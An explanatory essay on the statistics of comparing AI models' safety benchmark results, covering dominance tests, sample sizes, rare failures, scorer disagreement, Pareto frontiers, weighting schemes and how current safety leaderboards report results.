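To show that model A dominates model B, an evaluator must show that A is no worse on every criterion and better on at least one. Both parts must succeed, so the evaluator can test each at the 5% level with no further correction for combining them. To show that the models are incomparable, the evaluator must show that A is better on some criterion and B is better on another. Each of these parts needs a correction for multiple tests because it could succeed on any of several criteria, but combining them needs no further correction.

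Claude and GPT-5 appear to meet this standard in the November 2025 table. If each domain has a quarter of the prompts, GPT-5 leads on system and operational risks by about 15 standard errors, and Claude leads on content by nearly four. Both leads exceed the 2.24 standard errors needed with four criteria, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the conflict between these two models.

### How many prompts a verdict takes

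A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size. Evaluators often aim for 80%. But if A is truly better on ten criteria and each of ten independent tests has 80% power, all ten will detect the difference only about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

The FDA gives the figure for two endpoints as 64% and advises careful thought before requiring success on more than two. It adds that the loss is different when endpoints are strongly correlated. Strong correlation is common in drug trials, which measure several outcomes on the same patients. Correlation reduces the loss less in AI tests that use different prompts for each criterion, because the sampling errors are then independent even if the models' true scores are strongly correlated.

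*Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials?* compares the sample sizes a trial needs when the effect is moderate. A trial with a single endpoint needs 64 participants per group. With two endpoints, it needs 78 per group to show an effect on at least one and 83 to show an effect on both.

For two failure rates, the number of prompts each model must answer is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²,

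where a and b are the models' true failure rates. For a one-sided test at 5%, z₁ is 1.645, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.842. If A fails 3% of the time and B fails 5%, the formula gives about 1,180 prompts for one criterion.

For an 80% chance of passing all ten tests, each one needs 97.8% power, because 0.978^10 is about 0.8. That raises z₂ to 2.01 and the number of prompts to about 2,560 per criterion, or 25,600 in total for each model. The table shows how this number changes with the claim and the design of the test:

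| Claim, with an 80% chance of success on all ten criteria | Prompts per criterion |
|---|---|
| A (3%) is better than B (5%) | 2,560 |
| The same, if the models answer the same prompts and B also fails half of those that A fails | 1,660 |
| The same as the first row, corrected for 56 claims among eight models | 5,050 |
| A (3%) is no worse than B (5%), with a margin of 1 point | 1,140 |
| A is no worse than B when both fail 5%, with a margin of 1 point | 12,700 |

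The last row requires the most prompts because the evaluator can rely only on the one-point margin, while in the row above A's real lead of two points adds to it. A model that is much safer on one criterion and equal on nine can therefore need far more testing than a model that is slightly safer on all ten. Doubling the margin cuts the number of prompts in the last row to a quarter.

Many published tests are too small to compare models with similar failure rates. DiagSafe averages about 320 prompts in each of its 11 broad categories. If model A fails 3% of prompts and model B fails 5%, and their failures are unrelated, a test on one category would detect the difference about 36% of the time. Tests on all 11 categories would almost never all detect it. If the failure rates were 10% and 20%, they would all detect the difference about 73% of the time. DiagSafe's dominance pairs with gaps of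 more than ten points are therefore more trustworthy than its ordering of models with similar rates.

These calculations treat every prompt as an independent observation, which often overstates how much evidence there is. If an evaluator writes 50 privacy scenarios and rewords each one 50 times, the 2,500 prompts contain much less information than 2,500 separate scenarios.

Neuhof and Benjamini analyzed the results of 15 models on MMLU in two ways, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of each prompt. When they counted every answer separately, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated the subjects as the sample, which is necessary for conclusions about new subjects, the intervals overlapped and any of three models could have ranked fourth. The average scores were the same in both analyses.

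### Failures too rare to count

A model with a true failure rate of 1% would get through 300 independent prompts without a failure about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is 0.049. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore rule out a rate much above 1%, but not a rate just below it, which would still be disastrous if the failure were a working recipe for a nerve agent.

If a model has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million.

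Comparing two such models is harder still. If each has no failures in 300 trials, their scores tie, but one could still fail hundreds of times as often as the other. Suppose A fails once in 20,000 requests and B once in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an evaluator would need about 370,000 prompts for each model.

"No worse" is easier to show. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points, about 3,000 answers from A without a failure are enough, even if B never fails. But this only establishes that A's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Few people would accept such a wide margin for a catastrophic failure, and narrowing it soon requires more tests than anyone can practically run.

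Drug trials have the same problem with deaths and other rare events. The FDA suggests combining them with more common events in one measure, such as whether a patient has a heart attack, has a stroke or dies. An AI evaluator could similarly count all serious failures together. But the FDA warns that a combined measure can improve while its most important component gets worse. An evaluator could also use harder prompts, such as jailbreak attempts, which produce more failures to count. The comparison would then cover only those prompts, and the models might rank differently on ordinary requests.

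When a criterion covers very rare catastrophes, the comparison between A and B will often stay unresolved, so the test data can't establish full dominance. An evaluator can still report that A dominates B on the other criteria and give an upper limit on each model's rate of catastrophic failure. Dropping the rare criterion without mentioning it would make the claim look stronger than it is.

### Checking results before a test is finished

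The usual 5% guarantee assumes that the evaluator picks the number of prompts in advance and analyses the results once. In practice, people watch results come in and stop when the order looks clear, which raises the chance of a false conclusion above 5%.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked the results 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test. The same methods were wrong less than 4% of the time when used once, as planned.

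Their own method was wrong in 1.6% of runs. For each ordered pair of models, it tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed share of it on every question that the first model will outscore the second. (It actually averages several gamblers with different stakes.) If the first model isn't really better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, however often the evaluator checks the results.

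The method then considers every possible ordering of the models, with ties allowed. The number of orderings grows from 13 for three models to 545,835 for eight, so larger sets need a computational shortcut. Each ordering implies that certain gamblers shouldn't make money. If those gamblers average 20 units or more, the method discards the ordering. It reports only the comparisons on which all remaining orderings agree, and from these it works out a range of possible ranks for each model.

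Khosravi and Huo call each reported comparison a "dominance", meaning only that one model has a higher average score on a single benchmark. These comparisons form a partial order. Each model has just one score, so criteria can't conflict, and pairs of models are left unranked because of uncertainty. More test questions can settle the order of these pairs, unless the models are truly tied. Under Pareto dominance, some pairs would remain unranked even with unlimited data.

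They tried the method on saved results for 395 language models. The table shows the share of real differences that it had established, on average, among the 20 highest-scoring models for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Halfway through | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 99% |
| HellaSwag | 49% | 96% |
| GSM8K | 22% | 96% |
| TruthfulQA | 17% | 82% |
| WinoGrande | 2% | 85% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0% | 82% |

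A "real difference" here is a difference in score on the complete benchmark, so the figures would probably be lower for claims about new questions. Models near the top were the hardest to separate. For 20 models spread across the MMLU leaderboard, the halfway figure was 91% instead of 50%.

The method can also save money, because an evaluator can stop testing a model once there are enough data to answer the question about it. Identifying the top three of the 395 models on MMLU took 6.2% of a full evaluation. But the set of models has to stay fixed from the start, and evaluators can't choose later questions based on earlier answers. If evaluators plan to check the results only once, early in the test, standard methods establish more than this one does.

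The same idea extends to several criteria. An evaluator comparing A with B can run one sequence per criterion and stop once they all show A ahead. The chance of ever falsely declaring strict dominance for that pair is still at most 5%, by the argument for the intersection-union test.

### Finding the frontier without settling every pair

A buyer who only wants to discard dominated models doesn't need to settle every pairwise comparison. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) presents a method that concentrates testing on models not yet clearly on or off the Pareto frontier.

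They use a "strict frontier", which leaves out a model only if another is better on every criterion. A model therefore can't exclude another that ties it on even one criterion. They chose this rule partly because somebody who cares only about the tied criterion has no safety or quality reason to reject either model, and may prefer the cheaper one. The other reason is statistical. If two true scores are exactly equal, no amount of data will show a difference between them, so a method that had to break the tie might never stop.

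The method is designed for sites like Arena, where users see two anonymous answers and pick the better one. For each criterion, it estimates each model's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Under the standard statistical model of such contests, this ranks the AI models by their underlying quality.

The method tests models in rounds. After each round, it calculates how clear it is whether each remaining model is on or off the frontier. If the evidence for the clearest case is strong enough, the method classifies that model, removes it, and repeats the calculation for the rest. When no remaining case is clear enough, it starts another round, which raises the total number of samples per model and criterion roughly fourfold.

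Shan and colleagues prove that the method finds the correct frontier with a probability of at least a chosen level, such as 95%. The number of comparisons it needs grows roughly in proportion to dK/Δ² for K models, d criteria and a smallest relevant gap Δ. Doubling the number of criteria therefore about doubles the comparisons needed, and halving the gap about quadruples them. They also prove that no method with the same guarantee can use far fewer comparisons in the worst case.

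They tested it on three sets of votes about answer quality:

| Dataset | Models | Criteria | Models on the strict frontier | Recorded votes | Average comparisons drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 35 | 5 | 3 | 73,135 | 86.8 million |
| SearchArena | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4,305 | 124.3 million |
| VisionArena | 12 | 8 | 3 | 23,458 | 8.8 million |

Some votes in VisionArena count under more than one criterion. The method found the correct frontier in all 100 trials on each dataset. It used 4 to 17 times fewer comparisons than a version that kept testing every model equally.

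But Shan and colleagues drew far more comparisons than there were votes by sampling the same recorded votes repeatedly, so they counted a result as right if it matched the frontier in those records, not the frontier among all users. To get the same guarantee about all users, SearchArena, where some models differed by only about half a percentage point in their chance of winning, would have needed almost 29,000 times as many votes as it had. The method may also be more cautious than necessary, since it made no errors when it was allowed an error rate of 5%.

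The main analysis left out votes for "tie" or "both bad", which made up 28% to 38% of the records. This choice also affected the Arena frontier. Counting each of these votes as half a win for both sides added a fourth model to it. Estimating the ties with a statistical model instead added the same fourth model but removed one of the original three. Neither method changed the other two frontiers.

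Reading a frontier straight from raw scores is riskier, because one lucky top score can put a model on it, and each added criterion creates another chance for this to happen. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that luck inflated the top scores on 14 benchmarks by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the data couldn't separate a leading group of 13 models out of 173. None of these benchmarks measures safety, but the same bias arises whenever people pick the highest of many noisy scores.

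Ordinary resampling doesn't reliably measure this uncertainty. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini (2026, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*), rank intervals from resampling contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when some models were truly tied, compared with 98% for intervals based on pairwise tests. Xu and colleagues use a variant designed to handle ties, in which each resample contains fewer tasks than the benchmark.

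### When the scorer changes the order

All these methods take the scoring as given. More prompts reduce sampling error, but they don't correct a judge that labels answers wrongly or uses a different standard of harm from the reader's.

Even a judge with the same error rates for both models makes dominance harder to establish. Suppose it catches 70% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers. If model A's true failure rate is 3% and model B's is 5%, their measured rates will be 4.0% and 5.4%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.4, and detecting it on one criterion takes about 3,000 prompts instead of 1,180.

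*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, a crossed study of five harm benchmarks, provides evidence on how much the scoring matters. The study collected one answer from each of 13 models to every prompt and gave the same answers to all five scorers, so differences between scorers on the same prompts can't come from resampling the models. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the average unsafe rate was 97% with that benchmark's own scorer, about 45% with StrongREJECT's and about 12% with JailbreakBench's.

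Changing the scorer typically shifted a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts. The pattern held for only eight of the 13 models, and the researchers call it suggestive given that sample size.

A scorer that is stricter with every model raises all the rates but doesn't necessarily change the order. In the study's rankings, the order did change across combinations of prompts and scorers. The researchers left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which labelled nearly everything unsafe. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models, and two models whose refusals had been deliberately removed stayed near the bottom. But a finance model moved across nine of the 13 positions, and two other specialised models each moved across six. These ranges combine the effects of prompts and scorers, so they don't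 show how much movement came from the scorer alone.

The prompts on which scorers disagreed most suggest how changing the scorer can reverse the order of two models. A model asked how surveillance cameras can reveal private information might explain the general mechanism without giving instructions. Strict scorers count this response as unsafe, while lenient ones count a response as unsafe only if it gives usable detail. A model that explains and a model that refuses can therefore be far apart under a strict scorer and tie under a lenient one. If the refusing model sometimes gives usable detail on other prompts, it can rank as safer under the strict scorer and less safe under the lenient one.

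A large sample from one benchmark isn't enough to show that one model is better on privacy, because the benchmarks' privacy rankings correlated at only 0.29 on average, compared with 0.84 for fraud.

An evaluator can require A to be no worse under every scorer that readers might reasonably accept. The intersection-union test then includes one test for each combination of criterion and scorer, and still needs no correction for the number of tests. Ten criteria and four scorers make 40 tests, so passing them all is harder, but if a model does pass, the claim that it dominates doesn't depend on which of the four scorers the reader trusts.

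## Weaker relations that decide more pairs

More prompts and better scorers can't rank two models that really are incomparable. Even if every score in the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 AIR-Bench table were exactly right, five of the 28 pairs would still be unranked. To rank them, an evaluator has to add an assumption about how the criteria trade off. Some assumptions rank only a few more pairs, while others produce a complete ranking.

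### Ignoring small losses

An evaluator can set a tolerance, the largest loss on a criterion that counts as no loss. Model A dominates model B within the tolerance if A is never behind by more than the tolerance on any criterion and is ahead by more than it on at least one. Statistical margins work similarly, but even unlimited data would not remove the problems with tolerances.

GPT-5 trails Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 0.05 on content risks and 0.02 on societal risks, ties it on legal and rights-related risks, and leads by 0.17 on system and operational risks. With a tolerance of 0.05, neither deficit counts, so GPT-5 dominates Claude. The same tolerance decides the other four incomparable pairs and gives a complete ranking: GPT-5, Claude, Qwen3, Gemini, Llama 4, GLM, R1, Grok-4.

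Two of these verdicts would change with a slightly smaller tolerance. At 0.04, Claude and GPT-5 are incomparable again, and so are Gemini and Llama 4. The published scores have two decimals, so GPT-5's real deficit on content could be anything from 0.04 to 0.06.

A tolerance can also remove a dominance relation. In the July 2026 table, GLM 5.1 dominates GPT-5.5 with two leads of 0.05 and two ties. Neither lead exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, so the two models become practically tied.

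Dominance within a tolerance adds the assumption that a small loss doesn't matter, however many criteria it occurs on. Almost stochastic dominance limits violations as a share of all the differences, but a tolerance limits each loss separately. With ten criteria, a model could trail another by 0.05 on nine, lead by 0.06 on one, and still dominate it within the tolerance.

The relation "no worse within 0.05" is also not transitive. Suppose models A, B and C score 0.90, 0.86 and 0.82 on one criterion. B is no worse than A within the tolerance, and C is no worse than B, but C is 0.08 below A, which exceeds the tolerance.

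On a single criterion, "better by more than 0.05" is still transitive. With several criteria, dominance within a tolerance can run in a circle, even when the models have the same three scores in different orders:

| Model | Cybersecurity | Privacy | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| V | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| W | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

U leads V by 0.08 on cybersecurity and trails by 0.04 on both self-harm and privacy, so U dominates V within a tolerance of 0.05. In the same way, V dominates W because it leads on self-harm, and W dominates U because it leads on privacy.

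#### Drift over several generations

Medical researchers call the build-up of small permitted losses "bio-creep". Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026), in *A victim of its own progress*, discuss it for migraine drugs and recommend basing the margin at least partly on the trials that compared the original drug with a placebo. *Efficient Delivery of Investigational Antibacterial Agents via Sustainable Clinical Trial Networks* recommends the simpler protection of comparing every new drug with the same high-quality reference.

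*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many AI developers assess "marginal risk", the extra risk relative to a baseline, but choose different baselines. It compares this with GAMAB (from the French for "overall at least as good"), a principle in European transport regulation that a new system may not add risk compared with the existing state of the art. The word "overall" suggests that a gain on one hazard can make up for a loss on another, which dominance doesn't allow.

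*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against using only existing models as the baseline. As companies release more models each year, the total risk could grow exponentially even if each model looks acceptable compared with the one before. The concern is greatest for open-weight models, because developers can't withdraw them after release.

### Narrowing the range of weights

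A weight set is the range of criterion weights that the parties to a comparison regard as acceptable. Under Sen's method, A is at least as good as B over a weight set if A's weighted sum is at least as high as B's for every weighting in that set.

A weight set usually contains infinitely many weightings, but it is enough to check its corners. Suppose the parties describe the set by linear conditions, such as "cybersecurity gets at least 25%". The set then has flat sides and a finite number of corners v₁, …, vₘ. Every weighting w in it is a mixture of them:

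w = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₘvₘ,

where the shares s are non-negative and add up to 1. Let L(w) be A's weighted sum minus B's. Because L is linear,

L(w) = s₁L(v₁) + s₂L(v₂) + … + sₘL(vₘ).

If L is non-negative at every corner, it is non-negative throughout the set. If L is negative at some corner, that corner is an acceptable weighting that ranks B higher.

For Claude and GPT-5, the differences (Claude minus GPT-5) are −0.17, +0.05, +0.02 and 0. If system and operational risks must get at least 25% of the weight and the rest can go anywhere, the weight set has four corners:

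| System and operational | Content | Societal | Legal and rights | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |
| 25% | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 25% | 0 | 75% | 0 | 0.028 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 75% | 0.043 |

GPT-5 leads at all four corners, so it leads under every weighting in the set. Let w be the weight on system and operational risks. The worst case for GPT-5 is when content gets all the remaining weight, and GPT-5 still leads there if 0.17w > 0.05(1 − w), which means w is more than about 23%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true threshold could be anywhere between 18% and 27%.

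The parties may instead agree only that every criterion deserves some minimum weight. The table shows how large this minimum has to be to settle each of the five incomparable pairs, next to the tolerance that would do the same:

| Verdict | Minimum weight for every criterion | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| GLM over Grok-4 | 1.6% | 0.01 |
| R1 over Grok-4 | 5.3% | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 over Gemini | 8.8% | 0.03 |
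| GPT-5 over Claude | 16.7% | 0.05 |
| Gemini over Llama 4 | 16.7% | 0.05 |

If everybody agrees that each domain deserves at least 10% of the weight, only two of the 28 pairs remain unranked. A minimum of 1.6% is enough to rank GLM and Grok-4, and few people would object to that. Ranking all 28 pairs requires a minimum of one sixth for each domain, which is close to equal weights.

Comparing models under a restricted set of weights never produces a cycle in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. If A's weighted sum is at least as high as B's under every acceptable weighting, and B's is at least as high as C's, then A's is at least as high as C's. Restricted weight sets also make it easy to combine views. If three regulators each name one exact weighting, a model that scores at least as high as another under all three also does so under every compromise between them.

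The method assumes that weighted sums are the right way to combine scores. The meaning of the weights also depends on the scale of the scores. If an evaluator replaces failure rates with their logarithms, for example, the same weights express different priorities. Someone also has to set the limits before seeing the scores, because the choice between a 20% and a 25% limit on system and operational risks can determine whether the method ranks Claude and GPT-5.

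### Winning on most criteria

Another approach is to say that A beats B if it scores higher on at least k of the d criteria. If k equals d, this is strict dominance. If k is half of d or less, two models can beat each other, so k should be more than half of d.

With k = 3, this rule ranks 27 of the 28 AIR-Bench pairs. Only the pair of Claude and GPT-5 stays unranked, because Claude leads on two criteria, GPT-5 leads on one, and they tie on the last. If a simple majority of the untied criteria were enough, Claude would rank above GPT-5. With a tolerance of 0.05, GPT-5 ranks above Claude because of its large lead on system and operational risks.

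Counting wins adds the assumptions that every criterion should count equally and that the size of a lead doesn't matter. A model that is ahead by 0.01 on three criteria can beat one that is ahead by 0.90 on the fourth. Two nearly identical tests also count as two separate criteria.

The rule can also produce cycles. Suppose k is 2 and models A, B and C score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2). A beats B on the first and second criteria, B beats C on the first and third, and C beats A on the second and third. In voting theory, where voters take the place of criteria, this is called Condorcet's paradox.

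A higher k makes circles harder to form. In a circle of n models, each model must beat the next on at least k of the d criteria, which takes at least kn wins in total. On any one criterion, at most n − 1 of the n models can beat the next, because scores that fell at every step could not return to their starting value. The d criteria therefore allow at most d(n − 1) wins, so a circle of n models can't exist if k is greater than d(n − 1)/n.

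With eight models and four criteria, k must be more than 3.5 to rule out circles, so only strict dominance (k = 4) is left. With k = 3, four models are enough to form a circle: (4, 3, 2, 1), (3, 2, 1, 4), (2, 1, 4, 3) and (1, 4, 3, 2). Whenever there are at least as many models as criteria, only strict dominance is guaranteed to avoid circles.

### Floors and strict priorities

A floor is a minimum score on a criterion. An evaluator who sets floors ranks every model that meets them all above every model that misses any. This ranking can't contradict dominance, because a model that dominates a passing model must pass too.

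Floors leave two models unranked if both pass or both fail, unless dominance ranks them. Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen3 pass a floor of 0.60 on every AIR-Bench domain, and the other four models fail it. This floor ranks Gemini above Llama 4, which scores 0.55 on system and operational risks, but leaves the other four incomparable pairs unranked.

Setting a floor means judging that nothing can make up for missing it, so its exact position matters. With a common floor of 0.80, Claude and GPT-5 both pass. At 0.82, only GPT-5 passes, because Claude's lowest score is 0.81. At 0.84, neither does. An evaluator who sees the scores first can therefore choose a floor that passes both models, only GPT-5, or neither, but no common floor passes only Claude.

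Floors are still useful when a limit has an independent basis. In *COPA*, Javaloy, Vergari and Valera (2025) give the example of a regulator that caps a measure of unequal treatment at 0.02. A floor is harder to justify when the score is only loosely connected to harm. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, frontier developers mostly define acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which use a model's capabilities as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm.

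Strict priority, also called lexicographic order, decides even more pairs. The evaluator ranks the criteria by importance, compares two models on the most important one, and looks at the next only if they tie. Two models are left unranked only if all their scores are equal. Strict priority also agrees with dominance, because if one model dominates another, the first criterion on which they differ must favour the dominating model.

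Strict priority relies on the extreme assumption that even the smallest lead on a more important criterion outweighs any loss on the less important ones. If system and operational risks come first, Grok-4 ranks above GLM because it scores 0.30 to GLM's 0.29. No two of the eight models tie in that column, so the other three columns don't affect the ranking.

Treating differences of up to 0.05 on the most important criterion as ties can make the ranking circular. Suppose models A, B and C score (0.90, 0.50), (0.86, 0.60) and (0.82, 0.70), with the most important criterion listed first. A and B tie on the first criterion, as do B and C, so the second criterion places C above B and B above A. But A scores 0.08 higher than C on the first criterion, which places A above C.

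### Ranking by successive frontiers

Some methods turn any partial order into a ranking without asking anyone for weights, floors or priorities. The table shows the results of three of them for the AIR-Bench scores:

| Model | Layer, from the top | Layer, from the bottom | Average rank | Rivals ahead, summed over criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 2 |
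| Qwen3 | 2 | 2 | 3.33 | 9 |
| Gemini | 2 | 3 | 4.00 | 12 |
| Llama 4 | 3 | 3 | 4.67 | 15 |
| GLM | 4 | 4 | 6.33 | 21 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 5 | 7.00 | 26 |
| R1 | 5 | 5 | 7.67 | 25 |

The layers in the first column are those that Schuff and colleagues suggest for leaderboards. An evaluator finds them by removing the Pareto frontier, then the frontier of the remaining models, and so on. A model's layer number is the number of models on the longest downward path in the Hasse diagram that ends at that model.

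The evaluator can also start at the bottom, and the scores give no reason to prefer either direction. The models that dominate no other model form the last layer, and the evaluator removes them and repeats. This also gives five layers, shown in the second column with layer 1 at the top. Gemini shares a layer with Qwen3 and ranks above Llama 4 when the evaluator starts at the top, but it shares a layer with Llama 4 and ranks below Qwen3 when the evaluator starts at the bottom.

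*Ranking with Ties based on Noisy Performance Data* (2024) studies how to sort objects into ordered groups that agree with a partial order. It requires the grouping to be unique when the partial order is a complete ranking, or when incomparability behaves like a tie. The AIR-Bench order meets neither condition, as Gemini, Qwen3 and Llama 4 show.

Sorting models into successive frontiers creates layers that models can share, and a model's layer depends on which other models are present. If Alibaba withdrew Qwen3, Llama 4 would move up to join Gemini in layer 2, though neither model's scores had changed.

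### Averaging over all compatible rankings

A full ranking is compatible with a partial order, or is a "linear extension" of it, if it never places a model above one that dominates it. For example, if we know only that A dominates B and C dominates D, six of the 24 possible rankings of the four models are compatible. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (Mesinga Mwafise, 2026) gives the same count for a case of this kind.

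The AIR-Bench order has 18 compatible rankings (2 × 3 × 3). Claude and GPT-5 take the top two places in either order. Qwen3, Gemini and Llama 4 take the next three, and Qwen3 must be above Llama 4, which leaves three arrangements. GLM, Grok-4 and R1 take the last three, also in three possible arrangements, because GLM must be above R1.

A model's average rank is its mean position over all compatible rankings. *An efficient data structure for counting all linear extensions of a poset* (2017) calculates it step by step from the models that could come last. Among Qwen3, Gemini and Llama 4, Llama 4 comes last in two of the three rankings and Gemini in one. If Llama 4 is last, Qwen3 is equally likely to be first or second, so its average position is 1.5. If Gemini is last, Qwen3 is first. Qwen3's average position among the three is therefore (2/3) × 1.5 + (1/3) × 1 = 1.33. Adding the two places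 above these three models gives Qwen3 an average rank of 3.33.

This method assumes a probability distribution without evidence for it, because it counts every compatible ranking equally. Grok-4 is above R1 in two thirds of these rankings, but that doesn't make it 67% likely to be safer. R1 leads on three of the four criteria, by as much as 0.19, while Grok-4's only lead is 0.02. Grok-4 gets the better average rank because GLM dominates R1 but not Grok-4. The method uses only which models dominate which, so the sizes of the leads have no effect.

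A weighted sum can also produce only 8 of the 18 rankings in the average, so the other 10 don't correspond to any view about weights. For example, no weights put both Claude above GPT-5 and Gemini above Qwen3, because the first requires a low weight on system and operational risks and the second requires a high one.

#### The cost of counting

Counting compatible rankings is hard in general. Dittmer and Pak (2018), in *Counting linear extensions of restricted posets*, cite a 1991 proof by Brightwell and Winkler that the problem is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of other counting problems. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

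Dittmer and Pak prove that the problem is just as hard for orders of dimension two. *Exact exponential algorithms for two poset problems* (2019) describes these as the orders of points in a plane under dominance. So counting can be hard even when a safety table has only two criteria.

The standard exact method for counting the full rankings consistent with a partial order takes roughly 2ⁿ steps for n models in the worst case. *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than $2^n$* (Oka, 2026) reduces this to about 1.791ⁿ for any partial order. The standard method wastes steps when many models are incomparable, because it tracks every subset of them even if they are interchangeable. Oka's algorithm sets aside a group of mutually incomparable models and tracks only how many of them are ready to be placed and which other model each must precede. For the 66 models on HELM's AIR-Bench leaderboard, the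 worst case falls from about 7 × 10¹⁹ steps to 5 × 10¹⁶, ignoring smaller factors, which is still far too many for an ordinary computer.

Evaluators can estimate average ranks from a random sample of compatible rankings. *Sampling of multiple variables based on partial order set theory* (2019) notes that listing all the rankings is unnecessary when only the averages matter. *Linear extensions of finite posets* (2023), a survey, describes methods for drawing such samples, including an unbiased one by Huber. With 66 models and 10,000 independent samples, the standard error of an average rank is at most a third of a place. Sampling makes the averages practical to compute, but it doesn't justify treating the rankings as equally likely.

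### Replacing scores with ranks

Averages can mislead when criteria have very different scales. Javaloy and colleagues re-examined a comparison of 14 methods for training one model on five tasks. The original measure averaged each method's relative improvement over a reference. The reference had almost no error on one task, so tiny changes there became very large relative changes, and ranking the 14 methods by the average gave the same order as ranking them by that task alone. Safety evaluators face the same problem. DecodingTrust, a benchmark of trustworthiness, uses eight separate rules to put its eight criteria on a common scale.

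COPA, the method that Javaloy and colleagues propose, uses one rule for everything. It replaces each score with u, the share of models in the comparison that score better on that criterion, so 0 is best. It then gives each model a total,

(|w₁u₁|^p + |w₂u₂|^p + … + |w_du_d|^p)^(1/p),

and prefers the model with the lowest total. The user chooses the weights w and the number p. With p = 1, the total is a weighted average of the ranks. Higher values of p penalise a single bad rank more heavily, and in the limit only the worst weighted rank counts.

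The weights determine how ranks on one criterion trade off against ranks on another. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, being in the top 25% on the first criterion counts as much as being in the top 75% on the second.

Javaloy and colleagues tried COPA on 2,148 language models from a public leaderboard, with six performance tests and carbon emissions as the criteria. Of these models, 487 were not dominated by any other. In a simpler comparison that gave equal weight to average performance and emissions, adding the raw scores selected a model in the top 1% for performance but only the top 87% for low emissions. COPA selected one in the top 18% for both.

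COPA is a good way to explore a large frontier, and for any finite p and positive weights it never selects a dominated model. With p = 1, though, it can't select some models on the frontier, whatever the weights. In the limit as p goes to infinity, it can select all of them, but it may also select a dominated model if the model that dominates it ties with it on at least one criterion.

COPA defines the distance between two scores by how many other models lie between them. The last column of the AIR-Bench table above gives the totals for p = 1 and equal weights, multiplied by a constant. Claude ranks ahead of GPT-5, although GPT-5 has the higher average score. GPT-5's lead of 0.17 on system and operational risks and Claude's lead of 0.02 on societal risks each count as one place.

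Percentiles estimated from only eight models are also imprecise. If the eight were a random sample from a larger population, the standard error for a model near the middle would be about 18 percentage points, compared with one point for 2,148 models. Javaloy and colleagues warn that ranks hide the size of differences and that users should always check the original scores before deciding.

The result also depends on which models are in the comparison. Suppose the evaluator added two models that scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on system and operational risks and below both Claude and GPT-5 on everything else. Claude would drop two places on that criterion, its total would rise from 1 to 3, and GPT-5 would overtake it with an unchanged total of 2.

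## Reporting comparisons when many pairs are incomparable

Readers who see only a complete ranking can't tell which positions depend on a judgement about trade-offs. Publishers of safety results therefore have to decide how much to combine results from different tests. Among comparisons from the second half of 2026, Gray Swan's gives a separate result for each test, Artificial Analysis' combines several tests into one score, and FAR.AI's measures a single quantity.

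### What readers can conclude from three current formats

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker has 17 benchmarks and a separate report for each of 78 models. Its front page gives no overall score. A reader can look up two models and compare their results to see whether one dominates the other on the tests that both took, though this is slow with 17 benchmarks.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index combines five evaluations of how models respond to harmful and harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index counts answers to harmless requests because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the highest score. The index gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests because it covers only severe harms that almost everyone condemns. A model that scores higher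 than another at these weights may not do better on both kinds of request. Artificial Analysis also charts refusal rates separately, so readers can compare models on one of the two kinds.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four models under identical conditions. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attack that worked in every domain cost $58 to find for Grok 4.5, and a jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found no reusable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

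This leaderboard uses a single measure, so criteria can't conflict and no two models are incomparable. But the order of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is unresolved, because both costs are above $14,000 and one could be many times the other. Grok was much easier to break than either of them with FAR.AI's tools. The leaderboard doesn't measure privacy or cheating, and FAR.AI warns that its results don't certify any model as secure.

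### The case for and against a composite

The Safety Index covers 56 models, which make 1,540 pairs. Few buyers will read that many comparisons, but a composite score gives them a shortlist in seconds. The score also shows how far apart two models are, which a list of dominance verdicts doesn't.

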